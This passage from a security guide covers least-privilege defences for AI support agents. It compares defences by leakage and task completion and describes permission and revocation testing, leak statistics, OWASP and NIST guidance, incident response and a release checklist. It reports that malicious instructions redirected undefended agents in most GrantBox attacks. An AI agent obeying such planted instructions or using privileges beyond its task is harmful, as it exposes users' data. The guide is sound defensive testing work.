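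These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or making the decisions.

| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts what the user would permit | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6%, then 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6%, then 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% in both cases |
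| AC4A, which writes one access policy for each task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, then 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | No figure | 92.4%, then 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, but agents finished 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. A list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments had a leakage of 35.5%, compared with 0.2% for a list of the exact arguments each task needed. Most of the improvement over a plain list of tools therefore has to come from limiting arguments.

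The order of the first four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. Auto mode's score is clearly worse, but it is mainly meant to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and many of Ajar's unneeded calls are harmless reads. Ajar labels which calls a task needs, but AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of those labels. The rest depend on Ajar's rules.

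All five defences use a model, and when Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with identical input, between 2% and 9% of the decisions changed. A company that relies on such a defence has to run each test several times. A fixed rule, such as the $50 limit, produces the same result every time, so one test on each side of the limit is enough until someone changes the code or its settings.

### Removing permissions and revoking credentials

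Testers can find unneeded permissions by removing them one at a time and running the assistant's full set of tasks after each removal. If a task fails, they restore the permission and record which task needed it. If nothing fails, they leave it out while testing the next one. This matters when either of two permissions is enough for a task, because removing each one separately would cause no failures even though the assistant needs one of them.

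Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. If a task normally succeeds 90% of the time, one failure is weak evidence of a permissions problem, but three failures in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 1,000. A success can also mislead, because the agent may have used a more powerful tool when the usual one stopped working, so testers should check the logs to confirm that it used the expected tool. They also need to test rare jobs, such as restoring a backup.

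Testers should measure how long a credential keeps working after the company revokes it. They issue a new token, exchange it for a second one at the ticket store, revoke the first, and then try both every second until every system rejects them. They should revoke the first token immediately after the exchange, because a token that expires during the test would make revocation look faster than it is. They should also test connections opened before the revocation and any systems that keep their own copy of a user's permissions.

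Suppose a company takes ten hours to notice that tokens were stolen. Even if every system then refuses them within 60 seconds, the thief has had up to ten hours and one minute to use them.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers send 10,000 independent requests and find no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 10,000, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 0.03%.

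This result is weaker than it may sound. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day (200 × 250), so a leak in 0.03% of them would mean 15 leaks a day. The testers would need 150,000 clean requests to lower the bound to one leak a day.

The bound also applies only to the kind of request tested. Only very long prompts triggered Cloudflare's leak, so testing with short prompts would have found nothing, however many were sent. According to Digital Matters, the tests before launch checked status codes and whether the output streamed properly, but not what the answers contained, and the leaking responses passed both checks. The server had replaced the customer's text with a placeholder, so checking whether each answer addressed its own prompt would probably have caught the fault if the testers had also sent a long enough prompt.

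Testers will therefore learn more from requests chosen to strain the system than from a larger random sample. They should send prompts just below and just above each size limit, cancel requests while the cache is moving between machines, and fill the cache until the server has to drop entries. Giving the test server a small memory pool lets them fill the cache with fewer requests, but they also need a run with the live settings, since a mismatch in those settings caused Cloudflare's leak.

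The independence of the tests also matters. Sending the same question to one server 10,000 times may run the same few lines of code each time, which is closer to one test than to 10,000.

Some faults will still get through, so the software company can keep its two test tenants on the live service and search for their markers every day.

### Measures for a least-privilege system

A company comparing two systems needs several measures, because a poor system can do well on any one of them. For example, a system that refuses every call blocks every attack, but it also can't complete any task that requires a call.

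| Measure | What to count | Evaluations that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | Attack attempts that cause no forbidden action | Progent, causal gating; GrantBox for models without defences |
| Legitimate calls denied | Calls a task needs, or may reasonably make, that the system refuses | Ajar |
| Tasks completed | Ordinary tasks finished with the system on and off | Progent, causal gating, Ajar |
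| Delay | Extra time for each task | MiniScope |
| User burden | Approvals for each task, and how many people read them | MiniScope counts confirmations; Progent gives the share of updates that need approval |
| Audit quality | Actions an investigator can trace to a person and a permission | None of these |

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced GrantBox, which connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, email, files and other services. They wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions, then combined each request with five of the instructions. Each model faced 500 attacks while choosing each step as it went, and 500 while making a full plan first. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3, 90.55% of attacks succeeded in the first case and 79.05% in the second, or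 84.8% overall.

GrantBox gives a reason to enforce limits outside the model, but it doesn't test whether such limits work, because the researchers added no defences. They also don't report how many ordinary requests the agents completed.

Ajar, by contrast, measures what defences would allow, but Sharma and colleagues report no attack success rate because AgentDojo's standard attack didn't work on their agent even without a defence. That attack would have had a 0% success rate even against a defence that did nothing. The two results don't conflict, because they involve different models and attacks. But a company can't judge a defence by its attack success rate without knowing the rate when the defence is off. Ajar doesn't measure the delay or cost of the defences either.

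Audit quality is the easiest of the missing measures for the software company to collect itself. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace each important action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The company could pick 20 refunds at random and ask someone outside the team to name the worker, the original request, the permission and the rule behind each one. If that person can do this for 17 refunds, the score is 85%, and the company can use the other three to find out which records are missing.

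### OWASP and NIST guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten risks include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, and poisoned memory. For each risk, OWASP describes attacks and suggests ways to prevent them.

In February 2026 a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, could work for agents, and it asked for comments without setting requirements. One of its questions was how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

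The software company can test some of this guidance directly, but other parts give it nothing definite to test.

| Guidance | Where it appears | Can the company check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials limited to the task | OWASP | Yes, by using a token after it expires and for a different task |
| A permission check on each sensitive action | OWASP | Yes, by sending forbidden calls directly |
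| Separate memory for different users | OWASP | Yes, with markers |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | OWASP | Partly; a test can confirm that the action waits for approval, but not that the person reads the request |
| Logs that nobody can secretly alter | NIST, as a question | Yes, by trying to change an entry with the agent's and an administrator's accounts |
| A record of the agent's intent | NIST, as a question | Partly; the log can hold the request, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause |
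| No more autonomy than the task needs ("least agency") | OWASP | No; this is advice without a threshold |

OWASP's list is more useful for deciding what to test, while NIST's questions cover problems that still had no agreed answer. Neither document gives a pass mark, such as a maximum leak rate or a maximum time to revoke a token. A supplier that says it "follows OWASP" therefore tells a customer little unless it also provides test results.

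### Responding to a leak

If tenant A's text appears in an answer to tenant B, the company first has to stop the leak without destroying the evidence. It can take the affected feature offline, copy the logs and settings to an account that the service can't write to, and then revoke any credentials an attacker might have, including any keys in prompts and logs, like the two that NEAR AI had to revoke. If an attacker is still inside, the company should revoke the credentials at once, even if some evidence is lost.

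Next, the software company has to find the customers who received someone else's data and the customers whose data leaked. Cloudflare could identify the affected responses because they all came from over-long prompts. Working out whose text they contained is harder because it requires a record of which requests had recently used the same memory. The company should record the tenant, time, machine, prompt length and cache pages for each request. These records don't contain the customer's text, so it can keep them longer than the full logs.

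Thirty days of logs may not be enough. Asana's bug had probably been present for 34 days when the company found it, so a 30-day log would have lost the first four days. Keeping records without the conversation text for a year would let the software company identify the tenants involved even after it had deleted the conversations.

Under the EU's data protection law, the company would normally be processing shoppers' data on behalf of its tenants, so it would have to tell the tenants about a breach without undue delay. Each tenant generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

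NEAR AI published its report a day after its breach, while it was still investigating. It listed what the attacker had downloaded separately from what the attacker could have observed, and said it had found no sign of access to stored Private Chat conversations. Customers could act on that information even though it was incomplete. By contrast, IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of the public notice about Cloudflare's leak, lists the incident as "Minor". A customer who read it would have had no reason to ask whether their data had leaked.

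The software company can rehearse all this with its test tenants. Someone plants a leak without telling the response team, which then has to find the cause, list the affected tenants and draft a notice to them. The time the team takes is a better guide to a real response than a written plan.

### A checklist for the support assistant

The company should attach the evidence to each release, with the date and the software version, and repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes a model, role, tool or setting.

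| Before release, confirm that | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | A dated list of every identity's effective permissions, including accounts the cloud provider created |
| Each permission has a use | The task that fails without it |
| The code runner is closed off | Failed attempts from inside it to reach the metadata service and an outside address |
| Workers see only their own tickets | The ticket store's refusals for a colleague's ticket and another tenant's ticket |
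| Refund limits hold | Results on both sides of each limit, and payment records that match |
| Workers read approval requests | The share of harmless fake requests they refused |
| Programs from different tenants stay apart | A record of a new microVM for each program, and a check of software versions against known flaws |
| The model server keeps requests apart | The memory pool's size beside the longest allowed prompt, marker results for over-long and cancelled requests, and a timing test |
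| Documents, memory and logs stay apart | A clean marker search, and the leak it found with the tenant filter off |
| Revocation works | The longest time any system accepted a revoked token |
| Investigators can trace actions | The results for 20 random refunds |
| Suppliers keep tenants' data apart | Written terms on shared caches and stored prompts, and a timing test with two tenants |
| The team can respond to a leak | The time taken in the last rehearsal, with its list of affected tenants and draft notice |
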